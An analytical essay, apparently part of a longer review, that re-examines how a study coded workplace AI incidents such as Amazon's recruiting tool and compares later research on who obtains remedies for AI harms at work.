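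Amazon's recruiting tool is incident 37 in the database and one of the three cases where an internal complaint succeeded. The study codes it as one where workers with expertise and market power complained about software that managed people and got it fixed.

That description fits the engineers, but the tool didn't harm them. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 37*, lists the harmed parties as applicants to Amazon, particularly women. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan define a worker as someone an organization pays for their labor, so these applicants don't count as Amazon workers.

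The study's definition of a response includes action by "adjacent peers" of the people harmed, and Amazon's engineers might count as peers of the engineers who applied. But the definition also requires peers to act independently of management, and Dastin's article reports no such action before Amazon closed the project. The team found a fault in its own product and edited it, which was part of its job. The insiders acted independently when they talked to Reuters, but the project had already ended.

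Whether Amazon fixed the harm is also debatable. It stopped using the tool, which meets the study's definition of a fix, but it may have stopped because the tool didn't work rather than because the tool was biased. Nobody has reported that Amazon told any applicants or offered them anything.

Another of the three cases has the same problem, because the people affected were applicants to a doctoral program, not employees. The University of Texas at Austin used software to help select applicants for its doctoral program in computer science. Removing both cases changes the 3 of 3 to 1 of 1, and the 6 of 7 for workers with market power to 4 of 5.

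*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a study of the same database, avoids this confusion by separating employees from people who have to deal with AI in order to do something else, such as apply for a job. Under that scheme, Amazon's applicants would not count as employees.

Incident 37 supports a different conclusion if the applicants are the harmed group. They had no part in finding the fault or deciding how to respond to it, and depended entirely on engineers whom the tool did not affect.

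### Incidents that never reach the press

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan warn that press reports distort the picture of internal complaints. A company may be happy to talk about a complaint that succeeds, but a worker whose complaint fails may give up without anyone outside hearing of it. If the worker instead sues or calls a reporter, the study records the incident under that later response. A 100% success rate for internal complaints is therefore much too high an estimate for workplaces in general.

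Collier's letters of complaint to the dean of St George's failed, even though he had expertise and a secure profession. The case is too old to be in the study, but a similar one today would probably be counted as a success for legal action.

Other gaps in the data may hide inequality. Low-paid workers are less likely to know a journalist, so the database probably misses many incidents in which these workers got nothing. The legal success rate of 7 in 9 may also be too high, because few people sue without a fairly strong case. And 49 of the 71 incidents are from the United States, so the study can't show whether workers do better in countries with works councils or stronger unions.

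The number of incidents also depends heavily on how harm at work is defined. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan kept 71 of 577, or 12%. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) searched a later version of the database by keyword and found 57 labor-related incidents among 721, or 8%. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort the entries and classified 286 of 1,256, or 23%, as having happened at work. Ledford concludes that incident trackers built on news reports don't adequately capture harm to workers.

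### Later studies of who gets a remedy

Several later studies bear on the conclusions of the analysis of the 71 incidents, though none repeats it. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 AI incidents of all kinds from another public collection. It found compensation in 6%, the end of a product or feature in 4% and a change of design in 11%. At most 21% of the incidents therefore had something like a fix, less than half the rate in the workplace study.

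The difference may be partly real, because a worker usually knows which employer to blame, while the victim of an anonymous deepfake doesn't know who made it. It may also come from the methods, since Nedzhvetskaya and Tan searched for follow-up reports and court records when an outcome was unclear, whereas Xiao and colleagues had a language model read the incident summaries and linked articles.

Xiao and colleagues' findings support the argument about power. The people affected appeared mainly in public outcry and lawsuits, and almost never among those who decided on compensation or changes to the product. Richards and colleagues similarly found that only 48 of 962 incidents had a formal public response from the organizations involved. They also found tentative evidence that organizations harmed by AI got fuller responses than individual users did.

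*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the idea that powerful workers get their way. It covers 43 disputes and finds that organized pressure often failed when a demand threatened an institution's main interests. Employee protests helped end Google's work on Project Maven, a military AI program, but later protests against Project Nimbus, the company's contract with the Israeli government, failed. The Nimbus contract prevents Google from withdrawing its services. Both protests came from Google employees, so their power in the job market doesn't explain the difference.

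Pi and colleagues found that disputes ended quickly when the harm was obvious, someone was clearly responsible and the institution had a cheap alternative. Stanford's vaccine dispute met all three conditions and ended within the year. The case against Workday has been much slower, partly because any harm is spread across thousands of applicants and many employers.

The study also found that a fix on paper may not be carried out. People in Idaho who received disability care sued over software that had cut their benefits. In 2017 they won a court-ordered replacement, but the state hadn't fully introduced it by 2026. A study that records only whether there was a fix could count such a case as a success years before the people affected noticed any change.

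The makers of a system may not object to it even when they know it well. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues describe software that Amazon used to dismiss delivery drivers, based mainly on measures such as punctuality. An engineer said the company considered the program a great success whose benefits far outweighed the "collateral damage." The drivers had the stronger claim of harm, but changing the system took knowledge and access that the engineers had.

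Employees of technology companies may also lose their influence when they lose their jobs. OECD's *Meta Sued for AI-Driven Layoff Discrimination Against Employees* (2026) describes a lawsuit by 26 former Meta employees. They allege that AI helped select people for layoffs and disproportionately chose those on medical, parental or disability leave. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1584*, the layoffs were in May 2026. Many of these employees would probably count as powerful under the study's definitions, yet they went to court, as the riders and make-up artists did.

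Few countries protect workers' right to act together over AI. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that 35 countries address AI discrimination in employment or algorithmic management. Only Mexico, Singapore, Uruguay and Chile address the right to organize and bargain collectively over changes AI brings to work, and their rules are aimed specifically at platform workers.
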